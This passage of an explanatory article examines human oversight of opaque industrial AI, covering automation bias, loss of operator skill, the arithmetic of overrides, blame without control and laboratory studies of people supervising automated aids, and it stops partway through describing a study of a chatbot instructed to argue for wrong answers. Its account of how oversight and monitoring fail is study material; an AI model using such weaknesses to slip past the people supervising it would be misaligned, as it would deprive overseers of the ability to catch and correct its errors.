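# Human oversight of opaque AI systems in industry and business

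## Industrial AI, opacity and the meaning of oversight

Human oversight of AI in industry and business means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. Companies use AI to inspect products, predict breakdowns, adjust machinery, set prices and allocate work. Many of these systems are called opaque, or "black boxes", because the people who rely on them or supervise them cannot see or follow how they reach their outputs. This makes oversight harder because supervisors have less information when deciding whether to stop a system.

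A circuit board factory might use a camera to photograph each board and a neural network to give the photograph a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). A worker sees the photograph, the score and a picture of a faultless board on a screen, and approves or rejects the board. This example is simplified but close to a real job. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that copied this arrangement from a Siemens electronics factory and gave workers 35 minutes to inspect 200 images, or about ten seconds each. If a board scores 31 but looks fine, the network may have detected a faulty component or reacted to dust on the lens, and nothing on the screen shows the worker which of these happened.

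The company that developed the network is its provider, and the factory is the deployer. The worker is an overseer, the person who monitors the system and can intervene. An operator runs a machine or plant and may also be its overseer. If the worker approves the board despite its score, that is an override, a human decision that replaces or blocks the system's output.

### What companies use AI for

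Algorithms can now handle inspection, quality control, maintenance and production scheduling, which once relied heavily on manual work, according to Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*. In maintenance, this means servicing machines when a model detects early signs of wear instead of at fixed intervals. Manufacturers also use AI to forecast stock and schedule staff, according to National Law Review's *AI in Manufacturing*. Business Standard's *AI and humans are bonding with machines in the factory* reports that at ACG, a pharmaceutical firm in Mumbai, models trained on more than two years of production data now recommend starting machine settings, which operators enter and then refine.

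ACG's system gives advice, while other systems act without waiting for anyone, for example by changing a price on a website or sending an order to a supplier. National Law Review's *Five Steps Every Manufacturer and Supply Chain Manager Should Take*, a piece of legal commentary, describes a semi-autonomous tier between the two, in which the system proposes an action and a person approves it. It also gives a hypothetical example of a system that acts on its own, in which a forecasting agent at a car-parts supplier gets demand wrong and cuts steel orders, leaving the company with a contract dispute, a shortage and a bill for express freight. Advice has no effect until someone follows it, but a person has to intervene to stop a system that acts on its own. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an advisory system is effectively acting on its own when a worker accepts every recommendation.

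AI adoption figures depend heavily on what is measured. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of American businesses, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees, were using AI in early May 2026. Earlier figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it then widened the question to any business function. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In the European Union, the share of companies using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, though the most common use was text mining, which has little to do with running a production line.

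*How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, places manufacturing in the lower half of American sectors for AI use, and an OECD chapter on the EU calls uptake in manufacturing "modest and highly fragmented". *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026) cites a software vendor's interpretation of Census data, according to which 87% of facilities had not yet adopted AI. Adoption is higher among large manufacturers. Holmes (2026), in *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, cites a 2025 Deloitte survey of 600 executives at large companies, 29% of whom reported using AI or machine learning across a facility or network.

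Software that manages people is much more widespread, at least when defined broadly. The OECD surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers and found that 90% of firms in the United States had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. These tools include scheduling and time-tracking software, and many contain no AI. Desmarais (2025) reports a narrower measure from a study for the European Commission, which found that a quarter of European workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made.

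### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. All three can occur in the circuit-board factory, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

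One source of opacity is secrecy. The provider may refuse to tell the factory which photographs the network learned from, or which defects it never tested. Training the inspectors would not help, because the provider is withholding the information. The factory can demand disclosure in the purchase contract, and a legislature can require it by law. A provider with real trade secrets to protect can open the system to an audit, a structured examination against stated criteria, under a promise of confidentiality.

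Even if the provider discloses everything, the inspector may not know what a score of 60 means, or that a network trained only on green boards may fail on blue ones. Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, write that plant operators and maintenance technicians lack knowledge of AI, and will turn a system off the first time it produces a false output they cannot explain. Both work for ABB, an engineering company that sells industrial systems, and they base this claim on experience, without giving figures. If they are right, operators need training, documentation in their own terms, and time to learn where the system tends to fail.

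Complexity remains a problem after both remedies. An image network can have millions of adjustable numbers, and none of them need correspond to anything an engineer would name, such as a solder joint. Even the provider's own staff can open the complete file and be unable to tell from it why one board scored 31. One option is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. An example is a short list of rules that rejects a board when a component sits too far from its place. Another option is a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a complex model's output after it is produced. An example is a heatmap that colours the regions of the photograph that most influenced the score. A company can also leave the model opaque and add an independent safety layer, which is separate equipment or software that keeps a process within set limits or shuts it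 down.

Tan and Hoffmann argue that industry can't simply avoid complex models by relying on the known physics of its machines. A detailed physical model of every machine would cost too much, they say, whole production systems are too complex to simulate in real time, and companies overhaul their plants every few years without updating the engineering data. They see promise in combining physical knowledge with machine learning, but expect wide industrial use to take longer.

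Surveys rarely separate the three sources of opacity. In the OECD's survey, 27% of managers who used algorithmic management tools said that people could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions. Many of those tools contain no AI, so part of that 27% is probably due to secrecy or lack of training, which a more interpretable model would not fix.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Lee and colleagues make the common claim that engineers find it hard to trust a model whose inner workings are unclear. The claim is plausible and fits Tan and Hoffmann's account of operators reaching for the off switch. But in some experiments, people accepted opaque advice more readily than advice they could inspect. The claim also conflates two things that need separate names.

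Trust is an attitude, a person's belief that a system will help achieve a goal in an uncertain situation. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output. An inspector may distrust the score but follow it because the line is moving fast, while a colleague may trust it but overrule it because the foreman blames him for every defect that gets through. This makes it hard to infer behaviour from a questionnaire about trust, or trust from a log of accepted scores.

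Human overseers should aim for appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong, rather than for trust or reliance in itself. A hypothetical example shows how difficult this is. Suppose the network inspects 1,000 boards, 20 of them defective. It catches 18, misses 2 and wrongly flags 30 good boards, making 32 errors. An inspector who accepts every output is right 96.8% of the time but corrects no errors. An inspector who overrides 20 wrong outputs and 30 right ones corrects 20 errors but creates 30, raising the total to 42. Neither a high rate of agreement nor a high rate of overrides shows that oversight is working, because judging that requires knowing which boards were actually defective.

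The inspector who accepts everything may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what the automation misses, despite contrary evidence. For example, she might reject a good board because the network flagged it, although she can see nothing wrong. She might also pass a board with a missing component because the network passed it and no low score prompted her to look.

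### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three common phrases describe how closely a person supervises a system. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) explains them using guidelines the European Union published in 2019.

A human in the loop approves each action before it takes effect, so no board leaves the station until the inspector presses a button. A human on the loop watches the system work on its own and can intervene. The factory might let the network divert low-scoring boards automatically while a line supervisor monitors the rejection rate and halts the diverter if it jumps. A human in command has authority over the whole system, sets its goals and may withdraw it. In the factory this could be the production director, who decides how many good boards the company will scrap to avoid shipping one bad one. The same system can have people in all three roles at once.

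Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching the type of oversight to the level of risk, with people in the loop where risk is high or medium and on the loop where it is low. They concede that human review causes delay and can hinder urgent decisions. Software that adjusts a furnace several times a second may be far more dangerous than an inspection camera, yet nobody can approve each adjustment. "In the loop" and "on the loop" also describe only a person's place in the process, not how well that person can oversee it. An inspector with ten seconds per board and a quota to meet is in the loop even if she misses defects.

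### What effective oversight requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The preprint grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, and responds partly to the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It presents a conceptual framework and applies it on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises showed that people could use the framework to spot unclear responsibilities, but not that it prevents harm, and none of the four cases was set in a factory.

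Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has named the overseers, trained them and given them a place in its structure, so a technician who happens to notice a fault doesn't count. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so the presence of an inspector isn't enough to show that it works.

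On this account, monitoring depends on whether the relevant information is available and whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention depends on whether she is able to act, which includes having the authority and skill, and whether the action is feasible at that moment. Opacity mostly impairs monitoring, so an inspector may have a stop button but be unable to tell when to press it. Oversight can also fail at intervention, as when an inspector sees that the scores have gone wrong but has no permission to halt the line.

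Effectiveness comes in three forms, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the camera breaks, the inspector goes back to checking boards by eye, which works only if she still knows how and knows which boards have already gone through. The second is error detection. If the camera is running normally but a board with a missing component scores 94, she has to notice the error and override the score. The third is synergy, which requires the inspector to rely on the network appropriately, ideally so that together they make fewer mistakes than either would alone. In the invented example, that means fewer than 32 errors, and also fewer than she would make without the score.

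Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers, because the person at the screen cannot see everything. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when the inspector overrides one score. Systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system or the task around it. A quality engineer might find that the week's overrides cluster on boards with a new type of capacitor, and have the network retrained. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. An officer who finds that the factory is shipping more defects than its contract with a carmaker allows can insist on that retraining, whether or not the production department wants to stop for it. Information has to pass between the layers. An inspector who keeps overriding the same false alarm needs to be able to report it to someone with the authority to change the network.

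## Why opacity weakens a supervisor: the theoretical arguments

An inspector can override or report a false alarm only if she recognises it as one. If she cannot follow how the network arrived at a score, she has to judge the score by other things, such as the network's track record, what her colleagues say about it and what she can see on the board herself. The theoretical argument against opacity is that these substitutes tend to fail in the situations the company wanted a supervisor for. Much of this argument predates machine learning. Psychologists and engineers first made it about people supervising autopilots and chemical plants.

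### Trust when the process is hidden

In *Trust in automation* (2004), an influential account of trust in machines, Lee and See treat trust as something people fall back on when a system is too complex to understand completely. On this account, opacity increases people's need for trust, which complicates the claim that opacity erodes it.

Trust can draw on three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the company is using it for that. An inspector might know that the network was right about 97% of boards last month (performance), that it classifies solder joints partly by their brightness (process), and that the provider designed it for one type of board under one type of lamp (purpose).

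Knowledge of one kind lets her infer something about the others. If she knows about the brightness, she can expect trouble when the factory switches to a duller solder, before the network has scored any new boards. She would learn of the problem only from the network's mistakes if all she knew was the 97%. Opacity hides the process, and a secretive provider may withhold the purpose too, which leaves her with the track record and the system's reputation. Lee and See report that trust resting on a single basis can be volatile. Reputation is a poor second basis because it can change while the system stays the same. In one experiment they describe, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect.

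People can then rely on a system too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Both mistakes are self-reinforcing, because people who distrust a system don't use it and so never see it work well, while people who trust it check it less and may miss its faults. Two inspectors with slightly different first impressions of the same network could therefore end up at opposite extremes of trust.

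An overseer's trust in a system can also be about right on average but wrong for each part of it. Suppose the network is right about 99% of resistors but only 70% of a new type of capacitor. An inspector who trusts every score equally will waste effort on the resistors and pass bad capacitors. This inspector's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, meaning that trust tracks particular functions or moments and not just the whole system.

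Some of the experiments they review suggest that people need to be able to predict failures. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Understanding the process is one way to predict failures, but an honest list of known weaknesses from the provider might help people predict many of the same failures.

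On this account, opacity can maintain trust as well as reduce it, because revealing the process does not always increase trust. Lee and See expect operators to trust a method that they understand and that seems capable of the job. An inspector who discovers that the network has been reacting to dust on the lens will rightly trust it less.

### Losing the skill to take over

An overseer who judges a system correctly must also be able to act on that judgment. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation undermines this ability. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail.

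Taking over is difficult for someone who rarely does it. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may be a beginner again when it fails. Something is probably wrong with the plant at that point, so she needs more skill than usual. She also needs to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in within a minute has no time to do this.

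A company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, and then asks a person to check that it is deciding correctly. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The operator can't verify the decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. If operators must check the details, she argued, the computer has to use methods they can follow, at a speed they can keep up with, even if that is technically less efficient. Advocates of interpretable models make much the same argument today.

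Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a pipe is slowly clogging, a controller may open a valve a little further every hour. The flow on the operator's screen looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then there may be little time to act.

Loss of skill is just as easy to miss, as a model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) helps to show. The model adds up the evidence available for detecting an error:

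I = I₀ + NK + G

Suppose an inspection combines baseline evidence I₀, a human checker's contribution NK (the number of inspection steps N times the checker's skill K) and an automated checker's contribution G, so that the total is I = I₀ + NK + G. The chance of missing an error of size b is Φ(a − b√I), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a depends on how many false alarms the company will tolerate. As an invented example, let I₀ = 1, NK = 4, G = 11 and b = 1, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The inspection then misses 0.9% of errors. If the human's skill falls to zero, it misses 3.4%, and a factory might not notice the difference. But if the automated checker then breaks down, the miss rate rises to 74%, compared with 28% if the human had kept their skill.

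Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, according to the Straits Times column *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. An electronics factory could have inspectors grade some boards without seeing the scores. Practice has limits, though, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. It is also expensive, and operators of the most reliable systems may need the most practice, since they see the fewest failures.

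Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, and only part of her argument concerns opacity. Operators would lose just as much hands-on practice with a perfectly transparent controller as with an opaque one, but they might learn more from watching the transparent one because they could follow what it was doing.

### When overrides add errors

Even an alert and well-practised overseer can introduce more errors than she corrects, as did the inspector who made 20 correct overrides and 30 wrong ones.

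Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. The overseer catches and corrects a share h of those errors, and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct outputs. The error rate after her review is:

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Here e(1 − h) is the errors she misses and (1 − e)f is the errors she creates. Oversight helps only if the total is smaller than e, which is the same as saying:

e > f / (h + f)

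Suppose the network scores 10,000 boards and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. The inspector catches 80% of these errors, leaving 100. If she overrides 5% of the 9,500 correct outputs, she creates 475 new errors, and the total rises to 575. If she overrides only 1% of the correct outputs, she creates 95, and the total falls to 195.

| AI's error rate (e) | Errors caught (h) | Correct outputs wrongly overridden (f) | Final error rate | Oversight helps only if e exceeds |
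|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 5.75% | 5.88% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 1.95% | 1.23% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 1.19% | 1.23% |

In the last row, the inspector is as good as in the row above, but the provider has improved the network. She now does slightly more harm than good, because there are fewer errors for her to catch and more correct outputs for her to wrongly override. If the network's error rate fell to 0.1%, she would help only if she wrongly overrode fewer than about one in 1,250 correct outputs.

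She can't fix this just by becoming more or less suspicious. The more readily she overrides, the more errors she catches, but the more correct outputs she spoils. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity (how well she can tell the two cases apart) from the threshold at which she acts. Opacity reduces her sensitivity. If it hides whatever distinguishes a bad score from a good one, changing the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other. At worst she cannot tell them apart at all, so h equals f, and her overrides help only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from earlier studies that people's judgments about when to depart from an algorithm's advice are typically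 incorrect.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are in a factory. Suppose each error that survives costs 100 euros, because a faulty board reaches a customer, while each correct output that the inspector spoils costs 1 euro in scrap. In the example where she raised the number of errors from 500 to 575, she would cut their total cost from 50,000 euros to 10,475. Her wages and the delay she causes would add to that, but a company could reasonably want her there. If the costs were reversed, as when a needless shutdown ruins a whole batch, even an inspector who reduces the number of errors may lose the company money.

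A corrected output can also be wrong. An operator can rightly distrust a recommended furnace temperature and then pick another bad one, so h should count only the errors that she puts right. This problem doesn't arise when the only choices are approve and reject. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses similar accounting for a different problem, replacing the majority answer in a vote, but counts separately the cases where one wrong answer replaces another.

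A person's h and f can also vary. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026), how often reviewers accepted a false match depended on the algorithm that had selected the faces. The AI's error rate can vary too, and this may be the best argument for keeping an overseer who looks useless on average. The inspector in the last row of the table adds 0.19 percentage points to the error rate on an ordinary day. But if the camera slips out of focus and half the scores are wrong, she cuts the error rate from 50% to 10.5%, assuming she still catches 80% of errors. One such day in about 200 is enough to make up for the errors she adds on the ordinary days. Bainbridge's argument, however, gives reason to doubt that she would still catch 80% after months in which almost nothing went wrong.

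### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective at averting risks if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference. For a factory robot, this may require a working stop button or manual controls. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a broken stop button and for any arrangement in which the organisation ignores what the overseer does. A button that halts the whole production line at great expense is still a real option, even if nobody wants to press it. An overseer who has only a split second to override an output may also have no power over it in practice.

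Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what will happen if she does. Opacity harms oversight mainly by limiting this knowledge. But Sterz and colleagues require sufficient rather than complete knowledge, so an inspector need not understand every number in the network if she can tell when to reject its score and what to do next.

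Self-control means a supervisor can decide on an action and carry it out. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex when a robot is about to strike someone still counts as acting with self-control. An exhausted worker may lack it, as may one whose job is so dull that an ordinary person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to work design and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and some autonomy.

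An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk, but she may have reasons not to. A human resources manager may have to find the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper. An overseer who has to write a report after every override may let a bad output stand to avoid the paperwork, or because she doubts that she could justify the override.

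Explanations of the AI's outputs, the most popular remedy for opacity, mainly address epistemic access. They don't help an inspector who has no authority to stop the line. The conditions are a conceptual proposal, and Sterz and colleagues did not test whether meeting them prevents accidents. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the seminar behind the framework of Gaube and colleagues built on the same four conditions, but Markus Langer helped to write both papers, so this is weak independent support. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the word "sufficient" vague because different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power. Under the override calculation, which is one way to define sufficient knowledge for a particular job, the overseer knows enough if her corrections are worth more than the errors she adds.

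### Blame without control

Companies sometimes make a person responsible for a system without meeting these conditions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for events she had little control over, which protects the technological system.

Elish's industrial example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace the water because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Believing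 there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that this story left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who ignored a recurring filter problem and cut corners on testing valves. Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as requiring sufficient knowledge as well as control, so by their definition people who lacked crucial readings could not be fully responsible for misjudging the water. They caution against treating this definition as a legal one. The case also shows that opacity doesn't require machine learning. Engineers understood how the reactor worked, but the control room did not show its condition to the people in charge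 of it.

People without real control may not feel responsible. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. A company could therefore have an overseer who is blamed for an accident but felt little responsibility for preventing it. According to the Straits Times column, an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of it. One reason may be that managers who believe a person will step in have less incentive to pay for an automatic shutdown.

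### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Some philosophers think these arguments overrate explanations. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that medicine often relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Careful testing showed that both drugs helped, which gave doctors good reason to use them. London argues that demanding explanations from AI at the expense of accuracy could harm patients, and that regulators should insist on evidence that a system works for a specific task.

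In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek make a related argument about computer simulations. No person can follow every step of a large simulation, so they propose that a scientist may justifiably believe its results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. As evidence of reliability, they accept not only a track record but also formal checks of the software, comparisons with real measurements, tests of whether the results hold up when assumptions change, and expert judgment.

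This argument works well for the circuit-board camera. An electrical test can establish which boards are faulty, the factory makes thousands of similar boards, and mistakes show up quickly. If the network has proved accurate on this product under this lamp, the factory has good reason to use it, even if nobody can explain why one board scored 31.

Rare failures are harder to rule out from a system's record. If a system has run n times without a failure, and the runs are independent and alike, the factory can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a dangerous failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs therefore takes about 300,000 clean runs. A camera that scores a board every ten seconds would complete that many in about five weeks of continuous work, but a furnace controller that runs one batch a day would need more than 800 years. The factory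 therefore needs other evidence or protection for the furnace, such as engineering analysis, deliberate stress tests or a separate device that cuts the heat.

Even the camera's good record covers only the boards it has already inspected, and may not predict how it will perform with a new supplier's components or after its lens has slowly clouded over. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that matching trust to a system's trustworthiness presupposes a known correct answer and a stable standard for judging it. Board inspection usually has both, but pricing and hiring often have neither, because the company never learns how a rejected candidate would have performed and its own goals may shift. It is therefore unclear what would count as a reliable record for those decisions.

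Both London, and Durán and Formanek, could reply that explanations don't solve these problems either. A post-hoc explanation may be wrong, and a person who understands a model may still fail to foresee how it will behave on a new product. This is a fair reply, and it makes testing under varied conditions more important than an explanation that merely sounds convincing. But reliability can justify using a system without giving anyone the means to supervise it. An overall accuracy of 99% gives the inspector a reason to accept scores in general, but doesn't help her identify the one in a hundred she should reject. If the system's accuracy record is all she has, the override calculation suggests that the factory might do better to have her monitor changes in the system's performance instead of checking individual boards.

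A supervisor of an opaque system can still catch individual errors if she has other evidence about the case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that call workers were more likely to override an algorithm's risk score when it was badly miscalculated, because they drew on other information. Similarly, an inspector with a magnifier or an electrical tester can find a broken connection on a circuit board without knowing how the neural network missed it. Using the tester on a random sample of the boards that the network passes would also reveal a clouding camera lens, though only after some bad boards had gone through.

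## Laboratory experiments on supervising automated systems

An electrical tester helps an inspector only if she uses it and believes it over the network's score. Psychologists have studied this kind of behaviour in the laboratory since the early 1990s. In a typical experiment, volunteers run a simulated cockpit or plant with an automatic aid that works well for a while and then fails. Because the experimenters know the right answer and can have another group do the same job without the aid, they can tell which mistakes the aid caused, something factories can rarely do.

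### When a reliable aid is wrong

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people supervising the constant kind were substantially worse at noticing failures, but only when they had other work to do at the same time. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently with either kind.

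Psychologists call this kind of insufficient monitoring complacency, although laziness may have little to do with it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews later studies, including some that tracked people's eyes, and concludes that people shift their attention from the automated task to their manual tasks. This can be sensible, since an inspector who also has to pack boards gains little from studying scores that are right 99% of the time. The paper adds that both experts and novices become complacent. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

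Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at before they followed bad advice from an automated aid. They trained 56 engineering students to look after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, which could break down in nine ways, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. Fourteen students diagnosed every fault themselves. The other 42, in three groups, had an aid that named the fault when an alarm went off. For one group the aid only named the fault, for another it also listed the steps to take, and for the third it carried out the steps once the student agreed. Over two hours the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, but its nineteenth diagnosis was wrong.

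Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without one, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was not perfect and explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The share who accepted the wrong diagnosis ranged from 36% to 50% across the three groups with an aid, but each group had 14 students, so the highest and lowest differed by only two people.

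Of the 18 students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair, 11 had first opened every reading they needed to check it, and 7 had cut the check short. The readings were usually two to four mouse clicks away. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, but those who missed it did not. After a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues distinguished three ways of making this mistake: checking too little, noticing contrary evidence but discounting it, and looking at contrary evidence without taking it in.

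So automation bias doesn't require an opaque system. The students didn't need to know how the aid worked to catch its errors, because the evidence against it was on their own screens. Opacity may still make the problem worse. Merritt and colleagues report that people are more likely to be complacent about highly reliable systems, particularly when the aid doesn't explain its behaviour.

Even so, the students did better with the aid on average. They diagnosed almost all of the first 18 faults correctly, while the group without an aid got about 91% right. Over all 19 faults, roughly 2% of diagnoses were wrong with the aid and 9% without it. The aid alone would have been wrong about 5% of the time, so by the override calculation the students' supervision was worthwhile. But nearly all of their remaining mistakes were on the one fault that the aid got wrong. If that fault could destroy the plant,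 the company should worry more about the 43% error rate on it than the 2% average. Loft (2023, *Automated decision aids*) reports the same pattern in a simulated air traffic control task, where people with an aid were more accurate than those without one when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong.

How much the aid does also affects how well people perform, at least when it breaks down completely. In Manzey's experiment, all the students eventually had to work without help. Those whose aid had only given advice controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start, probably because they had practised, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse than at the start.

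Pooled results from eighteen experiments that compared different degrees of automation, including Manzey's, show a similar trade-off. With more automation, people performed better while it worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse when they had to take over by hand (−0.34). Their awareness of what the system was doing also tended to fall (−0.29). These figures measure how consistently the results point in one direction, not how much performance people lost. The correlations were stronger in experiments that compared an aid that only interprets the situation with one that also chooses the action (0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 when people took over). The −0.90 figure comes from at most six experiments, two of them from Manzey's own laboratory, so it is a weak basis for a general rule. Still, it gives a factory some reason to prefer a screen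 that points to a suspicious solder joint over one that tells the inspector to reject the board, if she may have to work without the screen.

### A formaldehyde plant with an AI adviser

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested a decision-support system built partly with machine learning. Their 47 participants, students with little knowledge of chemical engineering, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Each worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed and the student had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the hardest, a temperature fault set off a flood of alarms.

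Both groups had written procedures on screen for every alarm. One group also had a box of AI suggestions that showed the cause of a predicted failure, sometimes before any alarm, and a shortened procedure. The causes and procedures came from a probabilistic model that engineers had built from expert knowledge. A second program, which had learned by trial and error on the process, supplied exact settings for the controls. Because it was a black box, the screen showed its setting only if it fell within a range given by the first model. Otherwise the student saw only the range.

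Students with the AI reacted sooner, recovered from critical alarms faster, set off fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But they brought the plant back to a safe state about as often as the students without it, and when many alarms went off at once, they found it hard to recover the plant while following the AI's settings precisely.

The paper gives contradictory results for situation awareness, meaning how well a person knows what the plant is doing and what may happen next. The abstract and conclusion report that it rose with the AI, while the results and discussion report that it fell. The paper also contradicts itself on which group performed better overall, and gives group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48. It reports no significance tests comparing the groups. The improvements in speed and workload are plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether the AI made students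 more or less aware of the plant.

The experiment also did not test wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's settings as optimal and counted departures from them as errors. Within the AI group, students who followed the settings closely tended to recover the plant faster, as one would expect if the settings were good. The experiment therefore measures how much good advice helps a beginner. It provides little evidence about whether a beginner could supervise the AI, because the students never had the chance to show that they could spot a bad setting.

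Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to predict from the plant's logs which students were about to fail. They report 95.8% accuracy in the scenario with the flood of alarms, and suggest that such a model could be used to offer overloaded operators the option of handing control to the AI. They leave testing this to later work. An operator who accepted would be giving up control when she was least able to judge whether the AI was right.

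### Trust after repeated errors

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an adviser fails repeatedly, rather than once, as it did for Manzey's students. Undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and stated how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with a chatbot that the experimenters had told which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student.

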